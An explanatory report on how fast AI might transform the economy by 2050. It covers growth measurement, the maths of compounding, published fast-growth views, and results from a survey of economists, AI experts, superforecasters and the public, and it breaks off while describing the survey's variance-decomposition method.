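# How fast AI will transform the economy over the next 25 to 50 years: expert and public views and the evidence behind them

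## Two expectations for 2050 and how economic growth is measured

Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy by mid-century and in the decades after. Most economists and most of the public hold the moderate-change view that the next 25 to 50 years will bring roughly as much economic and technological change as the last 25 to 50 did, with AI helping to sustain growth. A smaller group, including many people who work on AI, holds the rapid-transformation view that AI could compress centuries or even millennia of progress into a few decades.

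Ajeya Cotra described both expectations for 2050 on an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…* (2026), recorded in October 2025 and published the following February. Cotra is an AI researcher who was then advising the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Many people, she said, expect 2050 to differ from 2025 about as much as 2025 differed from 2000, even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the strong sense of AI that can do everything humans can do, arrives around 2030. They think AGI will just drive the next round of mild improvement. Cotra sees "a pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will look as different from today's as today's does from that of the hunter-gatherers, because AI will have automated all intellectual activity. She likened this change to ten thousand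 years of progress. Someone could agree with her and still think an ordinary-looking 2050 quite likely.

Cotra also described the range of opinion. She thought an ordinary person or a mainstream economist would picture a 2050 with a slightly larger population, somewhat better technology and medicine, and slightly longer lives. At the other extreme, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a sudden jump to an AI so much more intelligent than people that it transforms the physical world almost at once. Others expect technology to approach its physical limits within decades, but only after a series of intermediate stages.

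Whether people want to slow AI down or speed it up depends heavily on which of these they expect. Cotra has found that people who fear catastrophe from AI tend to think it will overturn society within five years, perhaps within months, and want to stretch that to about ten years. Many who want to speed AI up think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35.

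### Output, output per person and productivity

Most of the argument uses gross domestic product (GDP), which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. To avoid double counting, the agency subtracts whatever producers use up in production, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts once, as part of the loaf. Goods and services are weighted by price. A Macmillan economics textbook explains that a simple count of items would be a poor measure of total output because a Ford Mustang is worth more than an iPad. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and "growth rate" here means the yearly percentage rise in real GDP.

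News reports usually give growth for a single quarter, scaled up to a year. In a recent example, The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), US output in July to September 2026 was about 1.1% higher than in the quarter before, or 4.3% if that pace lasts for a year. The first estimate had been 3.4%, and growth in the previous quarter was 2.2%. Swings like these are almost no help in predicting growth through 2050, so long-range forecasters use averages over several years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI experts, proven forecasters and the public, reports that total US growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025.

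GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, is a better guide to living standards than total GDP. Total growth is roughly growth per person plus population growth, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. US income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which discusses work by the growth economist Charles Jones. Total US output grew by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster than it is now. The same total rate today would therefore mean a larger gain per person, as Karger and colleagues point out about their own higher forecasts.

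An economy can produce more because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of those it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the second. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of labour and capital combined. In 2025, output in private nonfarm business, which excludes farms, government and nonprofits, rose 2.6%. Capital input rose 2.7% and labour input 1.1%, which the agency combines into a rise of 1.7%. The difference between output growth and combined input growth, calculated before rounding, is TFP growth of 0.8%. TFP growth has averaged 0.9% a year since 1987, and its averages for the business cycles since 1990 range from 0.6% to 1.3%.

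TFP is the usual measure of technological progress, though a rough one. Because it covers all output growth that inputs do not explain, it also includes gains from larger scale, better organisation and the movement of resources between industries. It differs from labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Labour productivity rose 2.2% in 2025. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, 0.9 points of that came from more capital per hour, 0.4 from a more experienced and educated workforce, and 0.8 from TFP (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). A boom in building data centres could thus raise GDP and labour productivity for years with little effect on TFP. An extra percentage point a year in a forecast would be a large but familiar change in GDP growth, but it would more than double the usual rate of TFP growth.

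None of these measures captures everything people imagine in a transformed world. A reader commenting on the forum version of the interview by Wiblin, the podcast's host, pointed out that AI now produces vast amounts of video and art so cheaply that they add very little to GDP. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices and better quality, but the corrections are messy, and the same reader thought the two camps would disagree less if they forecast physical output or energy use. That seems right for goods whose prices collapse, but the arithmetic of growth shows that this measurement problem can't explain the whole disagreement.

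### How growth compounds

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to the whole economy, including what earlier years added. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting size. Over a working lifetime, modest differences in the rate lead to large differences in the size of the economy.

| Yearly growth rate | Time to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) | Size after 50 years (today = 1) |
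|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 | about 500,000 |

The 2% row is close to the long-run US record for income per person. The 2.5% row matches the median economist's forecast of total US growth in the late 2040s in the survey by Karger and colleagues, and the 3.5% row matches the forecast that assumes very rapid AI progress. The last row, 30%, is the threshold for explosive growth in world output in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, and is roughly ten times the recent world rate. People can expect rapid transformation without expecting fifty years of 30% growth, since a single decade of it would make an economy nearly 14 times larger.

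Wiblin described an even wider spread of informed opinion. He said some thoughtful people expect AGI to add 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. Adding 0.3 points to a 2% growth rate would make an economy about 8% larger after 25 years than it would have been otherwise. An economy growing at 1,000% would reach eleven times its starting size in one year.

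An economy that accelerates late can still outgrow one that expands steadily. If it grows at 2.5% a year for twenty years and then at 30% for five, it finishes at about six times its original size, well ahead of one that grows at 5% throughout. Its growth would look normal for the first twenty years, so a forecast of ordinary growth up to 2030 is compatible with either view of 2050.

### Exponential and super-exponential growth

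Every row of the table shows exponential growth, in which the yearly rate stays the same. Growth is super-exponential when the rate itself keeps rising. An economy of size 100 that grows at 2% a year reaches 122, 149, 181, 221 and 269 at the end of each of the next five decades. If the rate instead doubles every decade, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, the sizes are 122, 180, 390, about 1,700 and about 27,600. The two economies are identical in the first decade, and the second is only a fifth larger after twenty years, so nearly all the divergence comes in the last three decades.

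Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a stricter definition: growth is super-exponential if its rate eventually passes every fixed level, however high. A rate that climbs from 2% to 3% and settles there does not qualify. Ord was writing about the capabilities of AI systems, but the mathematics carries over to output. The standard model makes the speed of growth depend on a power of current size:

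dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the size of whatever is growing, dA/dt is how fast it increases, and k is a positive constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, A still grows, but its percentage growth rate falls over time. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. With r equal to 2, for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, the next take 16, 8, 4 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

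Ord shows that super-exponential growth does not always reach infinity in finite time. If the speed of growth is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, the growth rate rises without limit, but A remains finite at every date. The economy whose growth rate doubles each decade follows a path of this kind. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction for economic output between a growth rate that rises forever and one that rises fast enough to produce infinite output in finite time.

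Trammell and Korinek do not take the infinities literally. They note that physics rules out infinite output and also endless exponential growth, so even the familiar 2% cannot last forever. They ask whether AI could put the economy on a path toward infinite output for a while, until land, energy or some other limit slowed it down. Ord likewise treats these equations as descriptions of a limited period, which may be short but still include an enormous rise in the quantity being measured.

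Writers sometimes use "explosive" for any super-exponential growth, which can be confusing. Constant growth of 30% a year is explosive as the table defines it, but it is only exponential. If an economy's growth rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% over several centuries, its growth is super-exponential, but the change is too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

### Capability, use and the effect on output

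How much AI changes the economy depends on how capable it becomes, how widely people and firms use it, and how much that use raises output. These are separate questions, though debates about AI often conflate them. For example, an AI system might be able to design any building while few architects use it. Even if every architect used it, the number of houses completed each year might barely change.

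Karger and colleagues tried to separate AI capability from adoption. Their survey described several possible levels of AI capability in 2030 and told respondents that these levels did not describe adoption, which might be delayed by regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as people do. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation, using a model to estimate what different paths for AI capabilities up to 2030 would imply for GDP, wages and unemployment. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

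A person can therefore expect very capable AI and small economic effects without contradiction. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, for example, Jones writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate. But Conversable Economist interprets his analysis as pointing to modest effects on total growth for a decade or two. Similarly, the economists in the survey give on average a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, while their median growth forecast stays at 2.5%.

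Sometimes, however, the combination rests on a vague idea of capability. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at DealBook, a New York conference, made up mostly of venture capitalists and technologists. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and about seven of the ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on the tension between these answers, they backed away from the definition and suggested that something like AGI already existed. Cotra had not raised her own hand for AGI by 2030, because she expected it somewhat later, yet she expected more change by 2050 than anyone else on the stage. The date someone gives for AGI is therefore a poor guide to what they think it will do.

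The moderate-change view is usual among academic economists, government forecasting agencies, superforecasters (people with a measured record of very accurate predictions) and the general public. The economists who hold it include William Nordhaus and Daron Acemoglu, whose work the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites on the sceptical side. The rapid-transformation view, which some hold as a forecast and others as a serious possibility, is common among researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, such as Cotra. A minority of growth researchers also support it, including Robin Hanson, Philip Trammell, Anton Korinek, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets out the case. However, the typical AI expert surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecasts US growth fairly close to its recent rate,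 so a person's profession does not determine which view they hold.

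## What "ten thousand years of progress" would mean

The claim that AI could bring ten thousand years of progress by 2050 can be read in two ways. It could mean that the next 25 years will change the world as much as the past ten thousand did, though the world changed slowly for nearly all of that time. Or it could mean that people will achieve in 25 years what they would otherwise have achieved by the year 12,000 at today's pace. Cotra means the first, as her comparison with hunter-gatherers in her 80,000 Hours interview shows.

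The second reading can't be a claim about GDP. At 2% a year, ten thousand years of growth would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶. The observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to yield a million times the current output of the world economy. The second reading is coherent as a claim about technology, but nobody knows what scientists would discover by the year 12,000, and they might reach physical limits long before then.

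### Repeating the past ten thousand years

Putting numbers on what Cotra means requires an estimate of the world economy around 8000 BC, when farming had begun in a few places. The Berkeley economist De Long (1998) made one in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. The ancient figures are backward extrapolations, so only their rough size matters here.

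De Long offers several versions, which differ mainly in how they treat new kinds of goods. He says he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could no longer buy anything invented after 1800, yet standard income figures would show no loss. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, so his preferred series multiplies the growth since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed the available datasets and preferred De Long's series without the adjustment.

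Both series stop in 2000. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) is more recent, but it starts in AD 1 and uses different prices, so it cannot be joined directly to them. The table instead extends De Long's figures to 2025 by assuming world output has grown 3% a year since 2000 and output per person 2%. Dollar amounts are in 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in living costs.

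| World measure | 8000 BC | 2000 | Growth factor, 8000 BC to 2025 | Yearly growth needed to repeat it in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, no adjustment for new goods | $357 | $6,103 | about 28 | 14% |
| Income per person, adjusted for new goods | $96 | $6,539 | about 112 | 21% |
| Total output, no adjustment | $1.6 billion | $38,300 billion | about 50,000 | 54% |
| Total output, adjusted | $0.43 billion | $41,000 billion | about 200,000 | 63% |

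So the same ten thousand years can require growth of 14% a year or 63%. The first is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and the second is about double it. Most of the gap comes from population, which grew from 4.5 million in 8000 BC, by De Long's figures, to over 8 billion now. Hanson (2000) points out that until a few centuries ago people typically consumed little more than they needed to survive, so world output roughly tracked the number of people.

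Growth in income per person seems a better reading of what Cotra said than growth in total output. Nobody expects the human population to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050. If total output rose 50,000-fold, 8 billion people would have an average income of about $500 million a year. Repeating only the past growth in income per person would give them about $280,000 a year. Total output could still be the right measure because AI systems and robots might multiply as people once did, and what they produced would count toward the total.

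Most of the growth in income per person over the ten thousand years also came after 1800. In De Long's unadjusted series, income per person doubled between 8000 BC and 1800, then rose more than eightfold in the next two centuries. At 2% a year, the whole rise since 8000 BC would take only about 170 years, or 240 with the adjustment for new goods. Fitting that rise into 25 years would therefore mean an acceleration of seven to ten times over 2% growth, rather than the 400-fold acceleration suggested by dividing ten thousand years by 25.

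### How fast the fast views are

That is close to the speed that William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, both at the research organisation Forethought, call "a century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They mean that all the scientific, intellectual and technological developments one would expect by 2125 at the past century's rate of progress would arrive within ten years. If income growth sped up by as much, 2% a year would become about 22%.

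They convey the speed by replaying the last century at ten times its real pace, starting in 1925. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, people walk on the moon in 1929, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. People would not think any faster, though, so the experience would resemble an ordinary century in which everyone was awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

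Their argument depends on how fast research effort grows, meaning the research thinking that people and AI systems do, counted in equivalent human researchers. The human part grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they combine two trends. Each year the same computing power can run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would multiply AI research effort by 25 a year. This adds little to total effort while AI does a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they call parity, total effort starts to grow at near the AI rate.

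More effort does not translate one for one into faster progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and the easy discoveries go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse capture both effects in a standard formula:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, S must rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Maintaining that speed as discoveries become harder requires 40% more effort each year, which is another 29-fold increase over the decade. Multiplying the two increases shows that a century of progress in a decade needs roughly 600 times today's research effort.

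They think AI would easily exceed this threshold. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing when AI reaches parity, and AI does not speed up its own development in a self-reinforcing way. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which gives more than 300 years of progress under the formula.

The argument's weak point is its formula, which treats thinking as the only input. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to around 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. But in a footnote they consider a different formula, which they credit to Philip Trammell. It assumes that researchers first do the work they can divide among themselves, until only experiments that must be done in sequence remain. Ten million times more effort then raises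 productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, only somewhat above the 15% that a tenfold speed-up requires, and this doesn't account for discoveries becoming harder to make. They concede that the case then no longer seems clear. The large gap between 10,000 and ten million therefore supports their conclusion much less than it appears to.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down. The decade would begin soon after parity, possibly a few years later, and in 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades. Cotra's dates are earlier. She expects AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, and thinks that a year or two later such systems could run their whole physical supply chain without human labour. She gives only "a pretty good chance" to the transformed 2050 that would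 follow.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a narrower prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Those five to ten years begin when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

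Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major new technique a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks better researchers could have found many of these sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He argues that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

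He also lists limits that more intelligence can't quickly overcome: the speed of cells, animals and hardware, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He is therefore very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which would require too many experiments to work first time. He is open to 1,000 years in five to ten, since many experiments could run side by side. He offers all of this as educated guesswork, and he is less confident about economic growth than about invention. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he does not expect by default.

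Amodei's later growth figures are more definite. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites his view that AI could push growth in advanced economies to 10–15% a year. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, treats sustained growth of 10–20% as plausible. OODA Loop also cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes that to mean growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would need only about 15% a year.

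Sevilla and Edelman, of the research group Epoch AI, gave a dated forecast on their organisation's podcast in 2025. They extended current trends in computing power, investment and automation to find the single most likely path:

- By 2030 AI adds a couple of percentage points to yearly US growth.
- By about 2035 it can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and growth reaches 10% a year.
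- By 2038 there are hundreds of millions of robots, perhaps billions.
- By 2040 their ability to forecast gives out, because the economy has entered a regime that their models do not describe.

The 10% figure is lower than many AI researchers would guess because cognitive automation alone reaches only part of the economy. They estimate that about 30% of US working time goes to tasks that people could do entirely remotely. Automating those tasks over a decade might bring growth of up to 10% a year, but they doubt it could bring 30% without robots. They compare this stage to a world moving about three times as fast as now, in which ten years would bring as much change as the 30 years from 1995. That is less than a third of the pace in MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade.

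Sevilla and Edelman consider the exact story very unlikely. One of them puts his median about a decade later, since he sees more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. The other dates full cognitive automation to 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They also disagree about what would happen after the robots arrive. One notes that energy use growing at today's 2–3% a year would take about a thousand years to match the full output of the sun, and doubts that growth could ever be a hundred times faster. The other expects AI to solve any obstacles.

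Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not expect such intermediate decades. As Cotra summarised their view for 80,000 Hours, developers hit more or less unpredictably on an AI that is to people as people are to mice or ants. Such an AI might soon invent, for example, tiny machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date or growth rate, but they are confident that everyone would die.

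### When GDP misses the change

In the world of Yudkowsky and Soares, where superintelligent AI causes human extinction, technology would advance faster than ever before while the economy of human buyers and sellers disappeared. A chart of GDP could show this as an economic collapse. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) turned five published AI futures into paths for world GDP per person up to 2050, including an intelligence explosion, modest growth and human extinction.

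Less drastic cases have the same problem. Suppose AI-led research cures ageing. Amodei thinks a compressed century of biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Many people would consider that the greatest change in history, but its effect on GDP could be small. A cheap treatment would replace much expensive medical care, and GDP includes spending on care but not the years of life gained. Healthier people would also work longer, but if that raised output by a fifth over 25 years, it would add only about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth. Something similar happened in the twentieth century when, by Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 while US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. It would also be too early in 2050 to know whether people would live to 150.

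Physical output can also grow much faster than GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories that build more robots, so that industrial production doubles every few years or even months. They mean the quantity of goods, buildings and infrastructure, not GDP. Farming shows why the difference matters. It employed a large part of the US workforce in 1900 but shrank to less than 1% of US GDP as it became vastly more productive, because people did not want correspondingly more food. If output of manufactured goods rose a thousandfold in 25 years, or 32% a year, it would add about 16 percentage points to yearly GDP growth as long as people spent half their money on those goods. If prices fell so far that people spent only a twentieth of their money on them, the same growth in output would add 1.6 points.

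Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of progress that can add little to GDP. Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would likely do most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, and one of them would not have been surprised if it settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, within five years. A proof made with AI came in November 2026. Mathematicians had sought one for more than 150 years, so measured by that time it was a great deal of progress. But theorems aren't sold, and national accounts value most research at what it costs, so the cheaper AI makes such proofs, the less each one adds to GDP.

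Mathematical proofs are also hard to measure in "years of progress". MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there could be a century's worth of progress even with no advances in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and similar subjects moved fast enough. But there is no agreed way to weigh a year of progress in mathematics against a year of progress in medicine. A decade that settled every famous conjecture but produced no new cures might count as a century of progress by their standard, though most people would not recognise it as one.

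Technology, physical output and GDP can grow at different rates. Technology is what people and machines know how to do, physical output depends on how much of that technology they build, and GDP depends on what buyers will pay for the result. Two people could both expect cures for most diseases and robots in every factory by 2050, yet one might forecast growth of 4% a year and the other 20%, because the first thinks spending will shift to things that AI can't make cheaper. GDP can also grow quickly without much new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, the rate that Sevilla and Edelman expect in 2035, largely with technology that richer countries already had.

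## What economists, AI experts and forecasters predict

The fastest forecasts so far come from a few people who chose to publish them. The best evidence on what larger groups expect is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which Coefficient Giving funded. Its 15 authors include Philip Trammell, one of the growth theorists who take explosive growth seriously, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on superforecasters. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

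The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour. Respondents first gave unconditional forecasts, based on everything they believed about the future. They then gave conditional forecasts, which assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. For GDP growth and a few other measures, they also gave a 10th and a 90th percentile. They thought the outcome had a one-in-ten chance of falling below the first and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the second.

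### Three versions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than people and with occasional help.

In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write novels that a mainstream publisher would accept with ordinary editing. Robotaxis can go anywhere a person can drive, and robots can load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.

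In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best human minds. Automated researchers cut years of work to months or days. One AI agent can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, adapt it into a film and negotiate both contracts, while other agents run the publishing house and the studio as well as a highly competent chief executive would. Robots can wash the dishes in any home, and fix the plumbing if it breaks partway through, faster than most people could.

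Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match for the world. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16.1%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

AI experts and economists agreed surprisingly closely about how fast AI will improve. The survey materials may have contributed to this, because they included the average forecasts of an earlier expert panel, which gave the slow scenario about a 30% chance, the moderate one 48% and the rapid one 22%. Forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a 16.5% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

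### Growth in the late 2040s

The table gives forecasts of average yearly growth in total US GDP from 2045 to 2049. The figures are medians, and the ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th. For the last two columns, Karger and colleagues combined each group's forecasts into one distribution.

| Group | Unconditional | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Chance of growth above 10%, unconditional | Chance of growth above 10%, rapid progress |
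|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 0.4% | 5.6% |

Even if AI can outdo people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030, the median economist expects growth 15 to 20 years later to be only one percentage point higher than otherwise. Karger and colleagues note that the US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. They calculate that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the unconditional forecast implies, which is about as much as it has grown since 2016.

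The AI experts disagree much more among themselves. If progress is rapid, a quarter of them expect growth of about 10% or more in the late 2040s, while another quarter expect 3.1% or less. A quarter also see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of about 16% or more. The fast views therefore have real support among AI experts, but they are a minority even there, and no group's median is close to 30%. The medians are also imprecise because there were so few respondents. The 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 7.0% for the AI experts' median of 5.3%, and 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists' median of 3.5%.

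The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are less informative because that period ends almost a year before the date by which AI is supposed to have reached the abilities in the scenarios. The unconditional median is 2.5% in all three groups, and the medians under rapid progress are between 3.3% and 3.7%.

### How the forecasts compare with official ones

A forecast of 2.5% is about the rate at which the US economy has grown recently, but official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages. Karger and colleagues found only two comparable forecasts for the late 2040s. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, forecasts growth of 1.3%, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, forecasts 1.6%. For 2025 to 2029 they found nine forecasts. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%.

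The median economist's growth forecast for the 2040s is therefore about one percentage point above the official baselines. Faster AI progress accounts for perhaps half of that gap, because the economists expect 2.0% growth even if progress by 2030 is slow. The rest could come from the effects of AI even in the slow scenario, or from greater optimism about the economy in general.

AI's expected effect is easier to see in the forecasts for total factor productivity (TFP), which grew by about 1.0% a year in the five years before the survey. The median economist expects TFP to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030 and 1.5% in the late 2040s, or 2.5% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. The CBO expects 0.8% and 1.1% for the same two periods. AI experts' unconditional forecast for the late 2040s is slightly higher than the economists', at 1.7%, while superforecasters expect 1.0%, no higher than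 the recent rate. The computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 points a year to TFP growth. The median economist expects AI to add about as much by the late 2040s, a substantial effect but one the US economy has experienced before.

### Work and wealth

The forecasts for jobs differ more from past levels. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. The median economist expects 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or 55.0% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. For 2050, the AI experts expect 60%, or 54% if progress is rapid, and the superforecasters expect 58.2%, or 54.6% if it is rapid. The CBO projects about 62%. The annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

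Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million of the people missing from the labour force under rapid progress. The economists forecast that 59.2% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 55.0% if it is rapid. The gap of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. The estimate is rough because it assumes that AI displaces nobody in the slow scenario.

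The economists are also far from certain about labor force participation in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Their median range is 45.5% to 61%, and their combined forecasts imply about a 14% chance that it falls below 45%. They still expect unemployment of only 6%, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023 and a share last reached in 1939.

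### The reasons economists gave

The economists' written explanations account for much of the apparent tension between their high hopes for AI and their modest growth forecasts. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies take time to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do so. Some also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the growth from AI. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

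One of the economists with the lowest forecasts thought GDP would leave out much of AI's benefit because many uses of ChatGPT are free. The same economist worried that if the gains from AI go mainly to the rich, demand might fall short of what the economy could produce.

People who forecast high growth expected it to come mostly from scientific breakthroughs. One economist expected AI to reach the abilities of the rapid scenario by 2050 regardless of what happened by 2030, but thought natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit sustainable growth to around 20%. A superforecaster who expected ordinary growth of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029 forecast about 8% for the late 2040s because they expected artificial general intelligence, quantum computers and fusion power.

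A few respondents took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Respondents were asked to enter −100% if human economic activity had ceased, and at least two entered it as their 10th percentile for the late 2040s. One was a superforecaster who saw a 40% chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives. The other was an economist who entered 20% growth for the best case, "material utopia for all".

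### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues concluded that people disagree about growth because they expect different economic effects from the same AI, not because some expect more capable AI. They were testing a claim by the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as concluding that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, such as 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, both made in 2023.

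They explain their method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by these chances, A's growth forecast is 4.4% and B's is about 2.8%. If B adopted A's 40%, B's forecast would rise to about 3.8%, which closes two-thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

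With real respondents the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a bell curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
2. Use those two curves, and the person's probability of rapid progress, to work out what he or she must expect if progress is not rapid. This merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one.
3. Pool everyone's curves, so that a random draw from the pool means picking a scenario, then a person, then a growth rate from that person's curve.
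4. Split the variance of the pool, a measure of how spread out the growth rates are, into parts with different causes.

The split relies on a standard identity in statistics:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

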